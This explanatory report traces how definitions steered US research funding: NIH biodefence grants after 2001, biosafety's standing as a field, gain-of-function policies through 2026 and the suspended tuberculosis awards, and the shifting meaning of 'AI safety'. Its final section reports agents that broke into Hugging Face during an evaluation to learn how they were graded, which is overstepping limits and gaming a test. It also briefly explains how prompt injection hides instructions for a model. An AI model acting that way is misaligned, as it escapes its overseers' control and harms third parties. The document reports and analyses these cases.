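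On 28 February 2005, 758 scientists sent a protest to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni. *Science* published it that week as Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, each signatory had either received NIH grants for research on bacteria or fungi or helped NIH review applications in those fields. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter and compiled its figures from NIH's public grants database, comparing awards from fiscal 1996 to 2000 with those from fiscal 2001 to January 2005.

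| Grants for research on | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change given in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons agents that NIAID had prioritised | 33 | 497 | Up 1,500% |
| Model microbes unrelated to biodefence | 490 | 289 | Down 41% |
| Disease-causing microbes unrelated to biodefence | 627 | 457 | Down 27% |

Biologists study model microbes, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, to learn how cells work in general. The letter slightly overstated the rise in the first row, because 497 is about 15 times 33, an increase of about 1,400 percent.

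The signatories described a "massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from research unrelated to biodefence, and called the result a crisis. They feared that the United States would miss the breakthroughs that new genomic methods were about to make possible. Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist who signed, contrasted the five deaths from anthrax with the millions that malaria, cholera and other infections cause. Carol Gross of UCSF, another signatory, still had her own grants but told the university that young people were finding it very hard to enter the field.

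The protest spread to NIH's own laboratories. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH staff scientists had also criticised the agency's priorities, and that Zerhouni had agreed to meet the organisers of both groups.

### NIAID's reply

NIAID answered on 17 March, in questions and answers published by NIH (2005), mainly by arguing that biodefence had not taken money from other researchers. It said the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefence, and would have given it to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security if NIH had not received it. NIAID wrote that NIH would have had $1.5 billion less in fiscal 2003 without this money. The figure matches NIAID's accounts if it includes $371 million for buildings as well as $1,162 million for research.

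Russo's *Biodefense funding struggle* independently supports the claim that another department might have got the money. It reports that President Bush's proposal for the Department of Homeland Security would have moved $1.7 billion from NIAID to the new department. Scientific societies lobbied against giving the department so much control over research.

NIAID also published its budgets and the number of its research project grants:

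| Fiscal year | Other research | Biodefence | Other grants | Biodefence grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $1,744 million | $33 million | 3,168 | 82 |
| 2001 | $1,999 million | $42 million | 3,242 | 95 |
| 2002 | $2,153 million | $187 million | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | $2,445 million | $1,162 million | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | $2,542 million | $1,600 million | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 | $2,646 million | $1,658 million | 3,280 (estimate) | 887 (estimate) |

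NIAID's spending outside biodefence grew by 23 percent between 2002 and 2005, while NIH's total spending outside biodefence grew by 17 percent. The number of NIAID's non-biodefence grants fell by about 6 percent after 2003, which NIAID attributed to a flattening budget and the rising cost of each grant.

It had three objections to Ebright's method. He had examined only four of the panels that reviewed applications on bacterial physiology, of which there were 21 in 2000 and 30 by 2004. He had also relied on a database that contained no funding amounts and was unsuited to keyword counts. For example, more abstracts mentioned "plague" than described research on the plague bacterium. Finally, the later period in his comparison was eight months shorter than the earlier one.

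The objection about time is correct, but the difference in the lengths of the periods explains only part of the fall. On a yearly average, grants for model microbes fell by about 32 percent instead of 41, and grants for other disease-causing microbes fell by about 16 percent instead of 27. Keyword errors would mainly affect the count of bioweapons grants, but that count rose so steeply that errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

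The number of panels matters more, because if NIH sent more applications on bacteria to new panels, awards from Ebright's four would have fallen even if the field had lost nothing. NIAID reported that the total number of awards for bacterial physiology rose sharply from 2003, but that total included biodefence grants, so it doesn't show that researchers on model microbes were unharmed. NIAID's budget table doesn't show this either, because "other research" includes large programmes on AIDS and immunology that could have grown while basic bacteriology shrank.

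Another problem, which NIAID did not mention, is that Ebright's later period began in October 2000, a year before the anthrax letters and two years before the large biodefence budget. Some of the fall could therefore have happened before there was any biodefence money to cause it.

### Were the funds diverted or added?

Most of the money was additional. The administration wanted to spend it on biodefence, NIAID's other budget kept growing, and no one has identified a plan to give the same $1.5 billion to basic microbiology. The signatories could reasonably argue that it would have done more good there, but that is a criticism of the government's priorities and doesn't show that NIH took the money from them.

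NIAID paid for a new anthrax vaccine partly with money from other research, so it went too far when it wrote that the new biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from research on other infectious diseases. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) had described the case two years earlier. The White House budget office told NIAID to develop the vaccine and obtain 25 million doses. Fauci had arranged an extra $250 million for this, but Congress objected to NIH buying medicines and withdrew the money. NIAID still had to pay for the vaccine, at a revised cost of $233 million over two years. In the first year, half of the money came from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research. In the second year, all of it was to come from biodefence.

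If the two years' costs were equal, research outside biodefence lost about $58 million, or a little over 2 percent of NIAID's 2003 budget for that research. NIAID found the money by shortening new grants by six months, so a five-year award lasted four and a half years. This also affected biodefence researchers. One team working on drugs against anthrax asked for five years and got three and a half, partly because of this cut. AIDS researchers believed that NIAID had already done something similar in 2002, when an AIDS centre in San Diego had to close temporarily.

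Some of the growth in biodefence funding came from relabelling existing research. NIAID explained that before 2003 it had paid for anthrax and plague research from its general microbiology funds. It moved such studies to the biodefence budget, which freed money for other grants. This transfer was probably small, since NIAID's table shows only $33 million of biodefence research in 2000.

NIAID also defined biodefence broadly. Its list of priority microbes had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*, so three of the diseases that the signatories had listed as important to public health were already receiving biodefence money. NIAID reported that between 2000 and 2004 its spending rose by 270 percent on *Salmonella* research and by 105 percent on tuberculosis. It gave no dollar amounts, but these increases weaken the claim that all the new money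 went to rare diseases. Researchers studying listed microbes could benefit whether or not they cared about terrorism, while those using harmless model species had a harder time making a case for the money.

The effect on staff is less certain than the effect on budgets. In 2004 applicants to NIAID had only a slightly better chance of funding for biodefence (25.9 percent) than for other work (23.5 percent). If fewer people were winning grants for basic microbiology, one reason may be that some had moved to biodefence and stopped applying. NIAID acknowledged that experienced researchers were taking up biodefence and saw this as a normal response to a new field. Alfred Sommer, dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins University, expected the money to attract many people who would achieve little and some able scientists who would make biodefence their career.

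Settling the dispute would require the applications and awards from all 30 panels, sorted by microbe and year, and the later grants of everyone who had worked on model species before 2001. Those records would show whether basic microbiologists lost grants, changed subjects or just had their applications reviewed by different panels. They would also show whether researchers who stayed in the field received less money, since a smaller share of a larger budget can still be the same amount or more.

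The money seems to have come before the label. The government decided to spend more because of the attacks, and officials then used the definition of biodefence to choose which research qualified. Recent efforts to drop the word seem to have followed the same order. In January 2026 NIH's leaders announced that NIAID would move away from its emphasis on HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness. The next month, Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported that NIAID staff had been told to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. Employees described this as the first step in the new plan, with a review of grants to follow. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget then funded research on emerging diseases and biodefence. Because the biodefence list was so broad, some of those researchers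 could probably describe the same work as research on common infections.

### Why biosafety stayed poor

Biodefence gave biosafety officers more work. NIAID planned two national high-security laboratories and at least 14 smaller regional ones, which would all need people to assess risks, train staff and inspect equipment. But a laboratory can pay for this work as a running cost without anyone funding research into how well the precautions work.

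*Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science* (Schwartz, Vogel and Brock, 2023) blames this partly on how people define biosafety. The standard American manual describes it as a way to safely handle and contain infectious microbes and other hazardous biological materials. The World Health Organization's definition refers to principles, technologies and practices. Schwartz and colleagues object that both definitions make biosafety sound like a set of instructions. They want to define it as "the study of biological hazards", aimed at preventing accidental exposure and release.

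Critics of the current definition of biosafety argue that it harms the field. University managers who see biosafety as compliance expect officers to enforce rules, and give them little time or money for experiments. Funders have no obvious programme for such experiments. Officers who do run tests often don't recognise them as research. Without a research field, there are few training courses and no clear scientific career, so universities struggle to fill biosafety posts.

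Schwartz and his colleagues give two examples of useful studies with no obvious sponsor. Many laboratories use lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV, to carry genes into cells. Staff commonly relax their precautions after 72 hours because they assume the cells have absorbed all the virus particles by then, but nobody has checked this for every type of inserted gene. The other study would measure how long an autoclave, which sterilises waste with hot steam, must run for containers of different sizes and contents. Laboratories might find they could safely use shorter cycles.

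The history of recombinant DNA supports the claim that biosafety research can be worthwhile. At Asilomar, James Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks. By 1977, scientists had examined the evidence on the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* and no longer thought it likely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH relaxed its guidelines over the years as research showed that some of the original precautions were unnecessary.

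But this history complicates the argument about definitions. The scientists at Asilomar had already asked for "high priority" research on how well containment worked and how long laboratory microbes survived outside. They noted that molecular biologists did not usually do such experiments and would need help from other specialists. Nearly 50 years later, Schwartz and his colleagues were still looking for sponsors. Leading scientists had recognised biosafety as a subject for research, but that had not secured it a lasting budget.

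The essay is also boundary-work. Members of the profession wrote it, and their new definition would give the profession a claim to research grants and higher status. The essay may still be right, but it offers no figures for biosafety funding, rejected applications or vacant posts. Its evidence of a staff shortage is a professional newsletter with several job advertisements. It also mentions the pandemic and the spread of gene editing, which could have caused a shortage by increasing demand for biosafety officers, however people defined the field.

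*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (Gillum and Vogel, 2026) gives more evidence about biosafety officers' working lives, based on a national survey of biosafety professionals, workshops, and a two-day meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026. Meeting participants said that universities often consult them too late to influence a project and give them too little authority. They also have to apply unclear rules that regulators may later interpret more strictly. One experiment may go through several overlapping reviews, including those for gain-of-function research. As a result, officers spend time showing that they followed the rules instead of reducing risks. Some soften their warnings for fear of damaging their careers.

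Gillum and Vogel also explain that biosafety is hard to fund because universities can easily count grants and publications but not the accidents they have avoided. They describe the result as "chronic underinvestment", but like Schwartz and his colleagues, they give no budget or staffing figures. Their study is not independent support for Schwartz's essay, since they cite it and he took part in the meeting.

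Unlike Schwartz, Gillum and Vogel think the main problem is how institutions organise biosafety, including whom officers report to, what they can decide and how much money they control. They compare biosafety to cybersecurity and financial controls, which organisations fund because a failure would be expensive, whether or not anyone regards them as sciences. Their own definition of biosafety, "the application of practices, controls, and containment infrastructure", is close to the kind that Schwartz and his colleagues want to replace. If they are right, a new definition would achieve little unless universities also gave biosafety officers more authority and money.

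Researchers could test the two explanations by submitting proposals like the lentivirus and autoclave studies to several funders and recording the reasons for each decision. If funders rejected the proposals because biosafety was outside a programme's scope, that would support Schwartz and his colleagues. If reviewers criticised the methods instead, weak proposals would be the more likely problem. The researchers should also search for containment studies under other headings, such as microbiology or engineering, because funders may already be paying for biosafety research that isn't labelled as such.

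A dedicated call for proposals would be another test. In September 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to provide for research and investment in "applied biosafety and biosecurity innovation". If an agency set aside money for this and biosafety officers submitted many good applications, that would suggest the main obstacle was the lack of a recognised funding category. If few officers applied because their universities gave them no time for research, that would support Gillum and Vogel's explanation.

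Researchers could compare biosafety officers with radiation safety officers, who also enforce rules at universities but can draw on health physics, a discipline with its own degrees and journals. The comparison could include vacancies, pay and turnover in the two jobs, adjusted for the number of laboratories each officer covers. If universities found radiation safety posts just as hard to fill, the lack of a scientific discipline would be a poor explanation for the shortage in biosafety.

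Schwartz and his colleagues cite nursing as a profession that gained from defining itself by its mission and its research. A historian could test that claim by checking whether nurses' research funding rose when they redefined their work or only after Congress created a centre for nursing research at NIH, with its own budget, in the mid-1980s.

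## What happens when a definition decides which grants are stopped?

When a funding ban depends on a definition, officials can stop existing grants within weeks, including some that nobody has shown to meet the definition. In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 research projects because they might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". At least 22 were on tuberculosis, which an earlier funding pause on gain-of-function research had not covered. In July 2026 the US government made the ban permanent, but NIH kept the projects suspended while it worked out how to apply the new rules.

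### From genetics to flu policy

In genetics, a gain-of-function mutation gives a gene a new or stronger effect, and a loss-of-function mutation weakens or removes one. One famous gain-of-function mutation makes a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be. Biologists routinely make both kinds of mutation to find out what genes do, mostly in work that doesn't involve dangerous microbes.

The term "gain of function" entered politics after two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets through the air. The experiments made headlines in 2012 and led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Critics feared such a virus could escape and start a pandemic. NIH had funded studies of this kind because they help scientists judge which new viruses might become pandemic. In October 2014 the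 White House paused the funding while it weighed the risks and benefits, so it had to define which experiments the pause covered.

### Five policies and their definitions

Since 2014 the definition has widened from three kinds of virus to almost any organism that can cause harm.

| Policy | Organisms | Changes | Effect | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Worse disease, or easier spread between mammals through the air | No new funding | NIH, with an internal committee |
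| 2017 framework | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Extra review | A health department committee advises, the funding agency decides |
| May 2024 policy | A long list of agents, plus possible pandemic pathogens | Nine kinds for listed agents, including drug resistance | Review | Researchers and universities, then the funding agency |
| May 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven outcomes, including drug resistance | Suspension or termination | NIH, under White House guidance |
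| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Nearly the same seven outcomes | Ban, or review of "potential" cases | Researchers, universities, the funding agency and a national review body |

The 2014 definition, quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, covered research that made one of the three kinds of virus better at causing disease or at spreading "among mammals by respiratory droplets". Newsday reported that scientists could still study naturally occurring strains unless they had reason to expect such a change.

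Even this short definition was open to dispute. In 2016 EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, proposed to test how well laboratory-made hybrids of bat coronaviruses infected animal and human cells. According to the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, NIH managers referred the proposal to an internal committee, which let the work go ahead (*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*). The case helps explain why critics of this research wanted a rule that left officials less discretion.

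NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra review before the final funding decision (The Verge Today, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). The new framework applied to experiments expected to produce a more transmissible or virulent pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It no longer named particular viruses, and it exempted natural strains and routine work on vaccines and disease surveillance.

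Separate rules covered "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could misuse to cause harm. The first of these policies, from 2012, listed seven worrying outcomes, such as making a microbe resistant to treatment. It covered only work with 15 agents and toxins, and it required a review of that work instead of banning it. In May 2024 the White House merged the dual use rules with the 2017 framework and lengthened the list of agents.

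On 5 May 2025, the day before the merged policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which superseded it. The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" using the seven outcomes from 2012, almost word for word, but dropped the list of agents. Experiments on drug resistance, previously covered by the dual use rules, now came under the gain-of-function name regardless of the microbe. The only other requirement was that the research "could result in significant societal consequences", and the order did not specify how likely or serious those had to be.

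The current definition, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps the seven outcomes but extends one from people to animals and plants. It also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Research now counts as dangerous if it is meant to achieve one of the outcomes, does achieve one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. The ban covers making a new virus but generally not designing one on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

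### How NIH chose the projects to suspend

Two days after the 2025 order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told researchers to look for it in their current projects, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May. In its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June, NIH said it would terminate projects that met the definition if foreign organisations ran them in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other projects that met the definition and consider no requests for exceptions.

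Researchers had until 30 June to report any project that NIH had missed. The University of Minnesota's guidance page for staff, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, called the order "fairly broad in its wording" and warned that researchers had no clear way to show that their work fell outside it. It advised anyone whose work met the definition to pause that work immediately.

NIH's leaders asked NIAID, the agency's infectious disease institute, for a list of projects that could fall under the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIAID's staff drew up the list, then removed the projects they judged not to be such research. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate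 and promised a final decision on each project under the White House's forthcoming policy.

By mid-July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli had written to the White House flagging another 172 for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), a research organisation that campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV. It drew on reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post*. The *Post* reported that Memoli had overruled the agency's experts by adding nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the experts considered safe.

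NIAID's staff had listed the projects that met the definition, while Memoli wanted the list to include every project that might meet it. In June NIH had announced suspensions only for projects that met the definition, but by July a possible match was enough. NIH could defend this as caution, because the pause was meant to be temporary and the White House had not yet settled the rules. But a laboratory that loses funding for a year has much the same problem whether the list was preliminary or final.

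### One tuberculosis project under each definition

Treatment Action Group found that most of the suspended tuberculosis awards used common techniques to look for genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. NIH had flagged 12 of the awards under the order's third outcome, which includes conferring resistance to treatment.

In a hypothetical project of this type, a team switches off the genes of *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* one at a time, grows the altered bacteria with an antibiotic and sees which survive. If bacteria with a certain gene switched off survive, the team may have found one way resistance arises in patients, but it has also made a strain that is harder to treat.

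The 2014 pause covered only viruses, so it would not have affected this project. The project is almost certainly outside the 2017 framework too. Tuberculosis spreads through the air and kills more people than any other single infectious agent, but the team is changing how the bacterium responds to a drug and has no reason to expect it to become more contagious or virulent. The 2024 policy included drug resistance among its nine kinds of change. But the government's guidance left the tuberculosis bacterium off the list of agents to which those nine applied, so the project would also have been outside that policy.

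Whether the 2025 order covers the project depends on how one reads its definition, which begins by describing research that enhances an agent's pathogenicity or transmissibility. An official who treats those words as a requirement would leave the project out. One who considers only the seven outcomes would include it, because the team has conferred resistance, intentionally or not, and a resistant strain could do serious harm if it escaped. NIH flagged 12 awards under the resistance clause, so the second reading evidently prevailed.

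The 2026 policy drops the opening words about pathogenicity and transmissibility, so the first official would lose that argument. The project could now end up in any of three positions:

- If the team is likely to produce a resistant strain that could spread and cause serious harm, the government will not fund the project.
- If reviewers see some chance of this but no substantial risk, the project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can go ahead after a national review.
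- If the team uses a weakened strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory, it could argue that no serious consequences are possible, and then neither category applies.

Some of the other suspensions are hard to explain under any of the definitions. Treatment Action Group, which has an interest in getting the grants restored, reads several of them as attempts to weaken the bacterium. A study that only weakened the bacterium would not seek or achieve any of the seven outcomes.

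### The 2026 ban and the projects still on hold

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. It also bans funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States. Agencies can still fund research in other countries if they are satisfied with the oversight there. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, though an interagency group will consider further rules for it.

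For potential cases, the researcher and a university committee assess the risks and write a plan to prevent any dangerous result. A single national body of officials and outside experts then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers must declare in writing whether each proposal falls into either category, and a university official must certify the application.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept the suspended projects paused after the policy's release. The agency would start to process them under the new rules only once it had issued its own guidance and the national review body existed.

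NIH said agencies' deadline for the guidance was 120 days, but the policy contains two deadlines, 120 days in one section and 180 in another. Counted from 20 July, when the White House approved the policy, they fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes an NIH notice of 16 November, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance and described the projects as paused. NIH therefore either missed the first deadline or met it at the last moment.

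The White House had already missed its own deadline. The 2025 order called for a new policy within 120 days, or by early September, but Reason (2025) reported that month that none had appeared. The policy came more than ten months late. By mid-November 2026, projects that NIH suspended in July 2025 had been on hold for 16 months, more than a quarter of a five-year grant.

### A clear prohibition or a vague one

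Officials say the policy replaces weak and confusing rules. In a press release from his department, HHS, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the government was "replacing weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published by ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office, describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective". NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) stressed in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the government had never explicitly prohibited such work before.

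Critics of the old system have a reasonable case. Between 2017 and 2025, a risky proposal faced at most another review, and the agency that wanted to fund the work usually made the final decision. Both parties had also worried about accidents. Reason points out that the previous three administrations had all imposed some restrictions.

The claim that the new standard is clear is less convincing. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls. He thought the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

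The policy's wording supports what Lipsitch said. Whether research is banned or needs a review depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but the policy never defines that phrase. Its introduction states that the most dangerous research should not happen "in any circumstance", yet a footnote to the definition lets officials weigh the benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. The policy also permits potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, but describes the safety plan for that research as "not a plan on how to allow" it.

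The policy could be too lax because researchers are the first to judge whether it covers their own work. The national body may check up to 25 percent of the declarations that a project is not covered, but it doesn't have to check any. A researcher who wants to avoid the review could decide that a bad outcome is "highly unlikely", which takes the project out of both categories.

However, researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and their universities face similar penalties. Reporting a harmless project leads at most to some paperwork and a few months' delay. A cautious university will therefore probably report doubtful cases, and some researchers will avoid the subject, much as researchers in 2025 dropped words that agencies were searching for. In practice, the definition would then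 affect more research than its text covers.

Critics also dispute whether the ban will make the country safer. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that he would rather see investment in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Such investment would pay for biosafety directly, whereas the policy mostly gives biosafety staff more projects to check.

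### Why a ban works faster than a promise

NIH made its first suspensions about ten weeks after the executive order. The National Nanotechnology Initiative took about two years to go from planning to its first budget. Agencies then had to invite proposals, and scientists had to write them and pass peer review, before any laboratory received a grant.

A ban requires almost none of these steps. The grants already exist, the agency has a database of them, and it can stop payment by sending a notice. The agency doesn't need new money from Congress or any applicants.

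If reviewers are unsure whether a project counts as nanotechnology, the applicant may miss one source of money but can describe the work differently and try another. But when officials are unsure whether a project is dangerous gain-of-function research, they can suspend it until someone decides, and its staff may leave in the meantime. Lifting the suspension takes longer than imposing it, because it requires guidance, committees and case-by-case judgements that the agency did without when it stopped the work.

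The suspensions are also unusually good evidence that a definition affected funding. They came after a dated, written order, and the flagged tuberculosis awards can be matched to one of its clauses. But NIH was cancelling other grants for political reasons in the same months, so some of these projects might have lost funding anyway. To check, researchers could compare the suspended awards with tuberculosis grants at the same universities that did not involve altering the bacterium, such as studies of how patients take their medicine. They would also need to find out how much money was withheld, because Treatment Action Group counted only the number of awards.

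The government already wanted to restrict this research before the definition existed, just as it already wanted to spend on biodefence in 2001. But that alone would not have led officials to tuberculosis grants, since tuberculosis had played little part in the arguments over laboratory-made pandemics. Officials targeted those grants because the order gave an old list of outcomes a new name and removed the list of microbes that had limited its scope.

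## What has "AI safety" been taken to include, and how does that change the count of money and people?

Researchers have used "AI safety" for work on keeping a superintelligence from destroying humanity, preventing accidents with household robots, and stopping chatbots from helping criminals. The field's apparent size depends heavily on the definition. Under a broad one, researchers published about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, while narrower searches return a few hundred. Funding estimates also depend on the definition, but the largest funder's spending has grown about sixfold since 2024 within a single category, so a change in definition doesn't explain that growth.

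### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, set out the idea of "Friendly AI" in a long 2001 paper, *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected that a machine able to improve its own design would become far more intelligent than people, and that its goals would then determine what happened to humanity. For him, the main problem was how to give the machine goals that were good for humans and make sure it kept them as it rewrote itself. Yudkowsky worked at a small non-profit he had co-founded, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Few academics took up the subject.

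In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the challenge of making a superintelligent machine act in its makers' interest. He compared it to an employer's difficulty in making sure that staff act in the employer's interest. His term covered both limiting what the machine could do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, and shaping its goals.

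At about the same time, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began writing about "value alignment". He objected to the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people often state their objectives badly, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell wanted machines to infer what people value from what they do, and to treat those inferences as uncertain. An ordinary university laboratory could work on this with existing mathematics.

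"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, focuses on accidents. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. The paper mentions superintelligence only briefly, because Amodei and his colleagues thought it more productive to study practical faults in the machine learning of the time. They listed privacy, fairness and security as neighbouring subjects.

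In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of those colleagues, narrowed "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what a person wants. A system that buys apples because it wrongly believes the person prefers them to oranges is mistaken but still aligned. This definition, which became known as "intent alignment", gave priority to the danger of a capable system that is trying to do something else, and left ordinary incompetence to other researchers.

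From about 2021, AI companies applied the word "alignment" to the training of chat models. Researchers at Anthropic described an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. In 2022 OpenAI reported "aligning" its GPT-3 model by having paid contractors write and rank answers, then training the model to produce the kind they preferred. This made the model much better at following instructions, which made it a better product. A company could therefore describe the same training as either product development or alignment research.

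Some people who had worried about extinction thought the old terms no longer described their work. Yudkowsky and other writers, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, began to use the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which was so clumsy that companies were unlikely to adopt it for work on making chatbots polite. Drexler had similarly replaced "nanotechnology" with "molecular manufacturing". The complaint about dilution also reached Washington, where the Center for AI Policy commented on the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) said that for some people "AI safety" had grown to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue.

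### Accidents, attacks and intent

Another way to divide the subject is by whether the harm is intended. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its records secure while giving biased diagnoses.

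The distinction matters because accidents and attacks call for different tools. In an example from Lin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line might corrupt. She adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that the numbers match. This doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. To catch her, Alice and Bob need a calculation that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues hope funders will use the distinction to decide how much to spend on each kind of risk.

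Other definitions draw the boundary differently. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the narrow sense, describing AI safety as research on "unintended behavior in AI systems". The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, also includes malicious use, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan a fraud. Lin and colleagues class tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards as an attack and place it under security.

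Many failures fit both definitions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Lin and colleagues call this a security breach, but add that a model may be vulnerable because its training left it too likely to follow such instructions, which is a safety flaw. A grant to make models ignore hidden instructions could reasonably come from either a safety budget or a security budget.

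An incident in July 2026 is harder still to classify. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. No person at OpenAI intended the break-in, which makes it a safety failure. But the agents had searched for a way in, and Hugging Face's staff needed the same defences as they would against a human hacker. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminals, states and insiders as adversaries. Their definitions depend on intent but don't specify whose intent counts when the intruder is an AI system.

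### Whose harms count

The best-known dispute over the scope of AI safety involved researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Elon Musk signed it. The letter warned that people might lose control of civilisation to machines, and it cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

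Bender, Gebru and two of their co-authors replied nine days later. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds instead of what companies were already doing, such as underpaying workers, taking other people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about AI's dangers, told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own. Later that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

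The two camps disagreed about whether AI might kill everyone and about what evidence should guide action. If there is even a small but real chance of extinction, it is reasonable to spend a lot on preventing it. Ethics researchers doubted the chance was real and preferred to act on harms they could document. They also suspected that talk of extinction suited the companies, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from regulation. They may be right about some executives, but that doesn't affect whether the danger exists.

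*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that equating AI safety with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons and misleads the public about the field. It may also turn people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures. A later paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), describes the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over scarce resources, including public attention and funding. It criticises the habits of attributing bad motives to the founders of AI safety and of dismissing ethics research as non-technical.

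That paper also compares 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers mostly with risks from abilities AI systems might gain. Both sets had a lot about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. The researchers selected the ethics papers by conference and the safety papers partly by laboratory, so some of the difference reflects the institutions they chose.

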